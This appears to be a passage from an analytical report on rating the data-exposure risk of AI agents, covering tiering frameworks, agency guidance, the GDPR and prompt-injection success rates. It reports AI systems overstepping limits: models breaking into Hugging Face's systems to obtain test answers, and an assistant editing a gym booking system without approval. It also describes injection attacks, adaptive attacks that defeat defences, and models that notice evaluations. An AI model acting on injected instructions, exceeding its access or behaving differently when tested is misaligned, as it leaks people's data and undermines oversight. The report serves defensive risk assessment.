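None of the three methods scores exposure to untrusted content. ARC covers the other two parts of an attack path. Its data sensitivity and aggregation scores cover what the model can read, and its data egress score covers how that data can leave. But two otherwise identical assistants would get the same twelve scores even if one read only documents written by staff and the other read email from strangers. "Prompt injection vulnerability" appears only in a checklist for coding assistants, which replaces a general checklist that affects the recommended controls but not the tier.

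The omission is easier to defend in CBRA. The Alliance deliberately focuses on consequences because threats change while the possible damage stays much the same. An assessor who assumes an attacker will get in doesn't need to work out how. But this approach gives a company no reason to review an assistant sooner if strangers can write to it.

The combination rules have the opposite gap, because they count untrusted content but don't grade how sensitive the data is. Using a tier and a combination rule together covers both factors, as long as a good result on one doesn't excuse a bad result on the other.

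A few other methods consider both. Natanzi and Tang give high priority to an assistant that searches a company's documents, because these are private and could also contain injections. They give medium priority to a public chatbot without tools. However, they only judge general types of system and give no rule for scoring a particular one.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) goes further with a framework developed at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The framework is also abbreviated ARC, for Agentic Risk and Capability. An assessor works through a register of risks instead of putting a system in a tier. The draft register includes injections through websites, files and on-screen content, and leaks through memory, databases and files.

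The assessor scores the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, taking the sensitivity of the data into account. The organisation sets minimum scores for impact and likelihood and deals with the risks that meet both. In one example, a research agent that searches the web starts with 38 possible risks. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these require 17 controls. Injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, since researchers have demonstrated it repeatedly and the attacker needs no access to the system.

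With those minimums, however, a catastrophic leak that scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood would drop off the list. The register also scores injection and data exposure separately, although the danger comes from having both. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks from combined capabilities may remain after the controls are in place. The framework divides its controls into essential, standard and best practice. The draft lists withholding personal data that an agent doesn't strictly need as best practice, a group it recommends for high-risk systems. For an organisation worried about leaks, that control belongs among the essentials.

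OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has a scoring system for a different purpose, which is to rate how much an agent's features worsen a particular security flaw. An assessor scores each of ten features, such as autonomy and access to tools, as 0, 0.5 or 1. This helps a team decide which flaw to fix first, but only after the team has found the flaws. One of OWASP's attack scenarios closely matches the fake delivery complaint sent to the retailer, except that the agent also deletes the original email to hide the attack.

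### Scoring the support assistant

The table gives ARC scores for the retailer's first design. The last column shows where another assessor could reasonably choose a different number.

| Dimension | Score | Reason | Judgement call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | Nobody checks a reply before it goes out | |
| Decision scope | 1 | It decides only how to answer one email | |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | Each email is a separate job | |
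| Action authority | 2 | It writes and sends messages but can't make payments | |
| System reach | 2 | It uses the mailbox, the search index and the customer database | 3 if customers' mail systems count |
| Blast radius | 3 | It deals with the public | |
| Persistence | 1 | It keeps no notes between emails | 2 if earlier messages in a thread count as memory |
| Reversibility | 3 | The retailer can't take back a leaked record | |
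| Control authority | 1 | It directs no other agents | |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | Privacy law covers customer records | 2 if "regulated" means only fields such as health and finance |
| Aggregation risk | 3 | An attacker can collect records over many emails | 2 if the assessor considers one email at a time |
| Data egress paths | 3 | Replies go to outside addresses | |

The average score is 26 ÷ 12 = 2.17. The highest score is 3, so the assistant is in Tier 3. Its autonomy level is 5, because staff can only watch, and that alone would put it in Tier 3. Making the judgement calls differently could move the average between 2.00 and 2.33, but would not change the tier.

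In CBRA, criticality is 2, since the assistant affects customers but staff could answer the emails if it failed. Autonomy is 3, because it uses several tools in a row with no approvals or limits on how much it sends. Permission is 2, for read access to sensitive data. Impact is 3, because an attacker could take many records and the retailer couldn't undo the leak. The result is

2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36

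Assessors could disagree about every score except the first. One might give autonomy a 2 because the assistant does only one kind of job, and impact a 2 because a single reply holds a limited number of records. Another might give permission a 3 because nothing inside the database separates one customer's data from another's. Depending on these choices, the total could range from 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 to 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54.

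Because there are no published cut-offs, the assessor has to compare the assistant with the Alliance's examples. The closest is an online shop's support chat that answers questions and issues refunds, which the Alliance calls medium risk because a mistake might cost some money or annoy a customer. But that example covers only mistakes, and the worst case for the retailer is the theft of every customer's record, so a high-risk rating is the safer choice.

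Amazon's matrix would put the assistant in Scope 3 or 4, because it sends emails that nobody has approved. Scope 3 fits better, because the assistant responds to customers' requests and doesn't choose its own tasks, though an assessor could call the email that starts each job an automatic trigger, as in Scope 4. Under Scope 3, the retailer would need to log all the assistant's actions, give it its own identity, monitor it as it works and have a kill switch. These controls would help staff notice and stop an attack, but some records could already have been stolen by then.

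### Whether two assessors would agree

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different readings of the rubric can lead to different results, as their own examples show. They count customer-facing question-and-answer agents as knowledge assistants and give that type a 1 for blast radius, although the rubric gives anything public-facing a 3. They also give transaction agents, which execute purchases and payments, a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Following the rubric literally would move both types from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

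Established statistics can measure how far assessors agree. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), which describes a different scoring system, recommends that several people score the same products and that the organisation report a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. The paper also recommends checking for a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences scores that should be independent. It reports no agreement statistic for its own results because individual scores were not kept.

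Agreement alone wouldn't show that a tier predicts anything. To test that, someone would have to assign tiers before release and compare them with later leaks or attack-test results. The publications on ARC, CBRA and Amazon's matrix report no such comparison. Khoo and colleagues and Syed and colleagues state that nobody has yet validated their frameworks empirically. A tier is therefore a structured opinion about risk, and a company shouldn't present it as a measurement.

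The retailer can run a small version of the agreement test in an afternoon. Two people, one from the team that built the assistant and one from outside it, score the assistant separately and then compare their reasons wherever the scores differ. A disagreement about permission, for instance, may show that the builders didn't know how much of the database the service account could read.

### When almost everything is high risk

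Under ARC, a single 3 is enough to put a system in the top tier, which could hold back useful products. Liu and colleagues raise this concern themselves, citing ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service. The service adopted the technology despite its high-risk features, and they say it now makes clinical work much more efficient.

They reply that no number of low-risk features should cancel out one high-risk feature. An early warning gives developers time to build safeguards. They also expect products whose developers ignore governance to fail once the rules become binding, so they think stricter review leads to better innovation in the long run.

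The example of the hospital's assistant supports the first part of this reply, since the assistant's low autonomy shouldn't excuse weak protection for patient records. But the reply doesn't address the problem of having too many systems in the top tier. If "regulated" includes all personal data, an application that can see one customer's address gets the same 3 for data sensitivity as one that can search a hospital's archive. Both may then need outside validation and the board's approval. A company with forty such systems will either wait months for reviews or start approving the systems without much thought.

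A company can reduce this problem by ranking the systems within the top tier. The inventory shows how many sensitive records each system can reach, and the path drawing shows whether an outsider can write to the model and receive its output. The retailer's assistant would be near the front of the queue. A staff tool that searched the same 200,000 records could wait longer, provided it left out the delivery notes customers write and couldn't send data outside the company.

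## Checking official guidance and data-protection law

Whatever method the retailer uses to assign risk tiers, it must comply with the law. If it sells to people in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what its assistant may do with their records, and the EU's AI Act adds a few duties. Cyber security agencies have also published advice on AI agents, which isn't binding but is stricter about sensitive data than either law.

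### The six agencies' limit

The Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, released a joint guide to AI agents on 1 May 2026. They tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

The guide defines neither term, so it's unclear whether "non-sensitive" describes the job or the data. The job of telling customers where their parcels are seems harmless, but it requires their names, addresses and order histories. Because the agencies warn about sensitive data in the same passage, the cautious reading is that both the job and the data should be non-sensitive, which would put the retailer's assistant outside the limit.

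One of the guide's invented scenarios is close to the retailer's case. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on old permission decisions when it should check each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A filter on incoming messages wouldn't have helped, because no customer sent a malicious email.

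### What would let an organisation go further

Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They advise deploying an agent with little access and autonomy at first, evaluating it continuously, and using the results to decide when to widen or reduce its access.

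An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent. These items bear most directly on data exposure:

- access only to the exact resources and operations the job needs, for only as long as it needs them
- credentials that expire when the job ends, in place of permanent keys
- a sandboxed environment with encryption and limits on the rate of requests
- a threat model for the particular system, and an incident plan that staff have tested

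The retailer's service account, with its standing access to 200,000 records, fails the first item.

However, the guide has no pass mark, so an organisation could complete the whole appendix and still not know whether its agent may read customer records. The agencies ask organisations to widen access based on test results, but they also concede that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly match real conditions, leaving gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

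The best way around this is to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. For example, the retailer can verify that a login returns only one customer's record whatever the model requests, but it has no comparable way to verify that the model will refuse every malicious email.

### Australia's statements in July and August

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a test in which OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability. To get the answers to the test, the models exploited an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was running, then connected to the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a site where researchers share AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

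The agency advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses, expand an agent's privileges only as assurance improves, and require human approval for sensitive actions. This advice is less restrictive than the May guide because it implies that agents may do some sensitive work if a human approves it.

The incident also shows a weakness in the inventory, because a model that can find new software flaws might reach more than its credentials allow. This is unlikely for an assistant that can only look up orders and send email, but much more likely for an agent that can run commands on a company's network.

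In the second statement, published on 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and had removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo the removal. The agency told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, so the limit from May still applied, at least for private users.

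### British and American advice on access

In the December 2025 post on prompt injection from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C recommends a more precise rule about data. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The idea comes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista.

The post doesn't cover text from several people, but the natural extension is that the model may use only what all of them may see:

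allowed data = *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

where *P*ᵢ is the data open to the author of the *i*th piece of text. With a stranger's email in its input, the retailer's assistant could use only public information. With a verified customer's email, it could also use that customer's record. If a search for a common name returned a second customer's record, including a delivery note that customer wrote, the two authors would have no private data in common. The software would have to discard the second record before the model saw it.

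This is stricter than delegated access, which depends only on the permissions of the person asking. It would have stopped EchoLeak, because the outsider whose email Copilot retrieved had no right to see the internal files. But it would also keep outside email out of answers about internal work.

After the joint guide, the NCSC published a blog post saying that an agent isn't ready for deployment if an organisation can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions (quoted in Greenberg). On 20 August, after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI models, the NCSC published interim advice recommending sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The interim advice also recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions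 its task requires, according to DIGIT. The retailer could do both before the formal guidance is published.

CISA (2026), the US federal cyber security agency and a co-author of the joint guide, announced it in a short bulletin. The bulletin repeats the warning against broad access to sensitive data but leaves out the guide's limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The bulletin is only a summary, so the omission probably doesn't mean that CISA disagrees with the limit. But a company that read only the bulletin would conclude that narrow access to sensitive data was acceptable.

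NIST, the US standards institute, published a request for information on the security of AI agents in January 2026. NIST asked about indirect prompt injection and ways to constrain and monitor what agents can access, but set no limits. The joint guide also refers organisations to NIST's older guidance on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request for access, even one from inside the organisation's network.

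### Singapore's framework

In its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's government treats access to sensitive data as one factor in a wider judgement. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the framework in January 2026. Version 1.5, released on 20 May and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA asks organisations to weigh an agent's benefits against its risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It lists factors for each:

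| Factors that affect impact | Factors that affect likelihood |
|---|---|
| How much error the use can tolerate | How freely the agent chooses its own steps |
| Access to sensitive data | Complexity of the task |
| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
| Whether it can change data, and how many kinds of action it can take | Whether an outside company supplies or runs the agent |
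| Whether its actions are reversible | Complexity of the whole system |

In IMDA's framework, sensitive data affects only the impact, and IMDA adds that the risk is greater if the agent can store such data between sessions. Access to external systems affects both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data to an outside system and can also pick up a prompt injection from one. The framework therefore covers exposure to untrusted content, which the three tier methods do not score.

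IMDA doesn't score the factors or set a threshold. After choosing a use, the organisation should limit the agent to the tools and data it needs, preferably with access controls that the model can't override. As a rule of thumb, a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than the user has. The organisation then decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

One of the framework's case studies shows why it matters who can write to an agent. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. When it built an agent for the public, it limited that agent to a selected set of data and had staff vet outsiders' messages before the agent received them.

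### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR has no separate rules for language models, but its general duties apply to any software that handles personal data. The UK has its own version of the law.

Under Article 5, an organisation may use only the personal data that its purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. Article 25 requires it to set up its systems so that, by default, they process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This applies to how accessible the data is as well as how much the organisation collects. The retailer's assistant needs only one record to write a reply, and ordinary software can fetch it. The retailer would therefore find it difficult to justify standing access to the other 199,999 by arguing that any customer might write in, even if the model never opens those records. Fines for breaking the minimisation principle can reach €20 million or 4% of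 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the available technology, its cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. It also calls for regular testing of security measures. It doesn't forbid an agent from reading sensitive data, but the retailer could hardly call a prompt injection unforeseeable, because the NCSC has publicly warned about them.

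Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, especially if it uses new technology. The law lists some of these cases, such as large-scale use of health data. For other cases, European regulators published guidelines in 2017 with nine warning signs, and they consider two signs usually enough to require an assessment. The retailer's assistant has at least two, because it uses new technology and handles personal data on a large scale, so the retailer should complete an assessment before release.

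The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned and set out measures to address those risks. The inventory and path drawing supply much of this information. A risk tier is less useful here if it mainly measures the cost to the company, because the law requires an assessment of harm to customers. If the organisation can't reduce a remaining high risk, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before the processing begins, which is the closest the GDPR comes to stopping a release on these grounds.

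Data-protection regulators have started to apply these duties to agents. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026 and is developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The French and Spanish regulators have also published on agentic AI, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

### What the AI Act adds

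The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. In the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, examples of high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, and credit scoring that could deny someone a loan.

A bank might have an assistant that answers questions about balances and can read every customer's account, and a credit-scoring system that receives a dozen facts about one applicant at a time. The credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because it affects whether someone gets a loan. Access to customer data doesn't by itself make the assistant high-risk, although the assistant could leak far more. Using the Act's categories to rank the two systems by data exposure would therefore wrongly put the credit-scoring system first.

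The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as the safety components of surgical robots

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards.

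For most organisations outside the public sector, the high-risk rules apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore release a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid those rules as long as it made no significant design changes, although the GDPR would apply throughout.

Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess how those systems affect people's fundamental rights. The amendment lets them reuse the relevant parts of their GDPR assessment.

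The Act's transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The retailer must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This duty doesn't restrict what the assistant can read.

### A ban on sensitive work or limits on access

The six agencies' limit would exclude many systems that organisations already use. According to IMDA, for example, agents at Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, read customers' tax filings, property documents and company reports, then draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. A fixed workflow starts the agents, they can't make decisions, and staff check their work at critical points. IMDA presents the system as an example of limiting risk through design, but the agencies' advice rules it out because the task is plainly sensitive.

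The agencies have good reasons for caution. They write for defence and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary business, and they have no product to sell. If no one can reliably prevent prompt injection or measure how often it will succeed, keeping sensitive work away from agents is the safest policy. IMDA, by contrast, wants to help companies adopt agents with confidence, and its case studies draw on companies' experience with their own systems. OpenAI advises customers to limit what an agent can read and send, but it makes money when they use agents.

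But a task's sensitivity is a poor guide to how much data it exposes. In another of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Salaries and bank details stay in a protected computing environment that does the calculations, and the agent receives only reference codes and general reasons for any problem. If the system works as the company describes, an injection couldn't extract a salary from the model's input, because the input contains no salaries. The agencies' wording excludes both this agent and one that can open the entire payroll file.

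When so many organisations exceed a limit, it also doesn't help them distinguish a careful design from a reckless one. Both sides recommend least privilege, gradual release and human approval for serious actions, but they differ on what an organisation should do when a useful task involves sensitive data. An organisation could reasonably treat the agencies' limit as the default and require a written case for each exception. The case should name the enforced controls that keep the exposure small, and a statement that the model usually refuses attacks shouldn't be enough.

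### Applying the law and the advice to the support assistant

The table compares the retailer's first design with the version that gives the model only one verified customer's record. The GDPR entries are judgements, and a regulator could disagree.

| Source | Status | First design | One verified customer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners: low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | Advice | Outside the limit | Still outside, on the cautious reading |
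| David C: the model's privileges drop to the author's | Advice | Fails, since a stranger's email can lead to any record | Passes, if the record contains no one else's text or data |
| IMDA: remaining risk must be tolerable | Voluntary framework | Difficult to justify | Reasonable if the controls pass testing |
| GDPR: data minimisation | Law | Difficult to justify | Much easier to justify |
| GDPR: security appropriate to the risk | Law | Probably inadequate, since safer designs are available | Depends on how well the identity check works |
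| GDPR: impact assessment before release | Law | Needed | Needed |
| AI Act | Law | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is AI | The same |

An assistant that answered only general questions, with no access to customer records or past conversations, would more easily stay within the agencies' limit. The GDPR would still apply, because the assistant would read incoming emails, which contain personal data.

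## Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed

The GDPR requires an organisation to weigh both the likelihood and the severity of a harm. For prompt injection, the usual measure of likelihood is the attack success rate, the share of attack tests in which the attacker achieves their goal. Published rates for a single model range from 0% to over 90%, so a buyer needs to know what each test involved before relying on the result.

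### What a test involves

A tester gives the model an ordinary task, such as answering an email, and plants an instruction in something the model will read while doing it. The tester also decides what counts as a successful attack. For the retailer's assistant, that could be a reply containing another customer's address.

A narrow definition of success can leave leaks uncounted. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. About 3% succeeded, but an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. If an agent sent out private data and then told the user, the attack didn't count. Nobody watches the retailer's assistant, so the retailer should count every reply that leaks data.

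Tests can use fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. It takes few resources and makes models easy to compare, but a developer may already have trained its model to resist those attacks. An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack based on the model's responses until it works or the budget runs out.

Testers also count attempts differently. Some report the share of all attempts that succeeded, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeded, which is usually much higher. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that such choices can shift a result by 50 percentage points or more. The article covers jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules, but injection tests have the same problem.

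### The FrontierBreach leaderboard

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, compares 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The tasks come from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. PromptArmor added attacks modelled on real ones its researchers had found. The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

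| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The average was 34.9% across the original 21 models, which don't include Gemini 4 Carbon. Newer versions often did much better, as with Grok and GPT. But Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will make its application safer.

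The label "k=5" on the leaderboard most likely means PromptArmor ran each test case five times. Every rate is a whole number of successes out of 210, which fits 42 cases run five times each. The label could instead mean that an attack counted as successful if any of five attempts worked. There would then be 210 cases, and the success rate for a single attempt would be lower than the rate listed.

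On the first reading, the margins of error are probably too narrow, because they are close to what 210 independent tests would give. If all five runs of a case always ended the same way, there would effectively be only 42 independent tests, and the margin for Claude Fable 5.2 would be about 9 points. The leaderboard clearly separates Claude Fable 5.2 from Grok 4.5, but it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is safer than Claude Fable 5.2.

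PromptArmor advertises the benchmark's high attack success rates against leading models. It also sells AI security services, so it benefits when buyers worry about attacks. Developers have the opposite incentive when they test their own models. The retailer also can't treat the benchmark's success rates as rates of data theft, because they include attacks with other goals.

### One model, many rates

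Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes several tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. The table adds Opus 5's FrontierBreach result.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Browser tasks, with all safeguards | Fixed | 0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one attempt | Fixed | 0.4% |
| Browser tasks, without safeguards | Fixed | 2.1% |
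| Coding, earlier AI attacker | Trained on the test scenarios | 2.7% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | Fixed | 4.8% |
| FrontierBreach | Modelled on real attacks | 10.0% |
| Coding, stronger AI attacker, with filters | Trained on the test scenarios | 18.2% |
| Coding, stronger AI attacker, without filters | Trained on the test scenarios | 90.9% |

The two coding attackers faced the same model in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Longer training on more varied attacks raised the success rate from 2.7% to 90.9%. Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test but doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because they don't know the target's setup and repeated attempts might get them caught. Those reasons are less reassuring for a public support mailbox, where anyone can send an email and study the reply.

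The same card shows why a company should test the whole product, since a safeguard against one danger made another worse. Claude Fable 5.1 has a safety filter that passes requests that appear to involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the stronger attacker and no injection filters, 56.9% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded. Every success came from a response by the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself.

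Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as the older Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model.

Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared documents from mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates rise with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks through connectors, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure is the relevant one for an application that reads outside content, and it means that nearly 3% of those injections succeeded. This doesn't conflict with the 7.6% on FrontierBreach, which came from a different model and test.

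Independent studies help most when they show what caused a difference in success rates. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an October study of 14 models that used adaptive attacks and isolated one variable at a time, so a tester can tell whether a rate changed because of the model or something else in the setup. The security vendor Cisco tested 15 commercial models and found attack success rates of 2% to 65% for single messages and 8% to 88% for longer conversations. A model's single-message rate didn't reliably predict its conversation rate.

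### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, is the main evidence against trusting fixed tests. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one's design. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adaptive attacks. For two defences that relied on careful prompting, as few as 1% of fixed attacks had succeeded, compared with more than 95% of adaptive ones.

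The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants. People broke the defences in every scenario, while the fixed attack they used for comparison succeeded in none.

Attackers in the study had ample computing power, and the study didn't measure how hard each defence was to break. An ordinary criminal's success rate might therefore be well below 90%. The study also tested each defence alone, while a product might combine several. Still, the result shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defence works.

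In July 2026, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% at 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. In September it was 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The testing setup also changed, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

Filters that inspect incoming text can lower an attack's chance of success. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, they cut the success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 90.9% to 18.2%, though at least one attack still got through in each of the 40 scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 5 with its reasoning turned off, the rate fell only from 40.3% to 37.5%. A company therefore can't assume that a filter's result on one model will hold for another.

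The evidence on training is also mixed. Nasr's team broke some defences that train a model on examples of attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research from November 2026 in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one thousands of times, which teaches a model little about new ones. Still, several developers' newest models resist known attacks far better than their predecessors did.

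### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At an illustrative success rate of 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% over ten attempts and 63.4% over a hundred. The retailer receives 1,000 emails a day. If one email each day carried an injection, the chance of at least one success within a year would be 97.4%.

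Nobody knows how many injections a support mailbox will receive. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections are rare on web pages, but an attacker who wants customer records can target the retailer directly.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures change nothing. Real results depart from it, as figures that VentureBeat reported for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on coding tasks show:

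| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, by formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula overestimates here because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose the average rate is 1% because attacks always succeed against one application in a hundred and never against the rest. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen application would then have a 1% chance of at least one success, not the 63.4% the formula gives. Anthropic found a milder version of this pattern when Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. Five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.18%, but all five were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was 2.5%. A company needs to find out whether its own application is the weak one, which it can't learn from an average.

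An attacker who can learn from a model's responses has an advantage over a model that doesn't remember earlier attempts. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a test with 21 scenarios in which an AI attacker sees each response and changes its approach, while the model under attack starts afresh every time. The success rate was 0–1% when they counted only the attacker's first turn, so a test that stopped there would make every model look safe. The retailer's assistant is in the same position as those models, because it keeps no notes between emails and the attacker can keep all the replies.

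Once an attack works, the attacker can send it again, perhaps with a success rate close to 100%. The retailer might block the sender before the hundredth attempt, but only if a person or software is looking for failed attempts.

### Whether low rates justify more access

Some security specialists would ignore success rates and assume that an injection will work. Willison takes roughly this view when he rejects filters that catch 95% of attacks. On this view, the retailer should ask only what the assistant could leak if an attacker controlled it.

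The opposing argument is that attack success rates have fallen far enough to justify access to more sensitive data. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 may have solved injection through web browsers, after no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If an assistant resists nearly every attack, keeping it away from customer records has a real drawback, since customers must wait for staff to tell them where their parcels are.

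The results for Claude Opus 5 are a good reason not to rely on low attack success rates alone. It looked almost immune in July, but in September a better attacker succeeded in 91% of attempts on coding tasks. The July and September tasks were different, but a company planning to expose 200,000 records could not know which result was closer to what its own attackers could achieve.

Even so, treating every rate as 100% discards useful information. Of two assistants with the same access, the one that fails less often will leak less. Access limits also can't reduce exposure to zero if the assistant must read at least one customer's record to do its job.

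A simple estimate shows how the two fit together:

expected records lost = attempts × success rate × records lost per success

Cutting the success rate from 10% to 1% reduces the expected loss tenfold, if the lower rate holds. Cutting the number of records within reach from 200,000 to 1 could reduce the loss per successful attack by a factor of up to 200,000. An access limit is also easier to verify than a low success rate. Access limits should therefore come first, and the success rate can then help decide whether the remaining exposure is acceptable.

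### Evidence that could lower a tier

None of the three tier methods measures how likely an attack is to succeed. An organisation that wants to consider success rates would have to add its own rule, such as allowing a system to move down one tier if the worst loss from a successful attack is small and the test results are strong enough. The rule shouldn't lower the data sensitivity score, since medical records are just as sensitive when attacks on them are rare.

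The estimate should come from tests of the application the organisation will release, including its tools, filters and any fallback model. The testers should be independent, know how the defences work and have time to adapt their attacks. They should report results for each scenario as well as the average, and count any leak of sensitive data as a successful attack.

They also need enough tests. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that would produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is about

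3 ÷ *n*

because (1 − *p*)^*n* is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. A hundred failed attacks are therefore compatible with a success rate of 3%.

This limit depends on how varied the attacks are. In the outside test of Claude Code's auto mode, none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded, which gives a limit of about 0.4% if every attempt was independent. But the attempts used 72 scenarios, and if repeating a scenario revealed nothing new, the limit would be about 4%. Zorz's warning about repeated attacks applies here too, so testers should count different attacks separately from reworded copies.

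Another reason to doubt very low rates is that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and might be more careful then. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, reviewers found that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, in a way that shaped a choice, in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changes the model's behaviour. The audits weren't injection tests, so the effect on attack success rates could be large or negligible. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic emails and a copy of the real system filled with invented customers.

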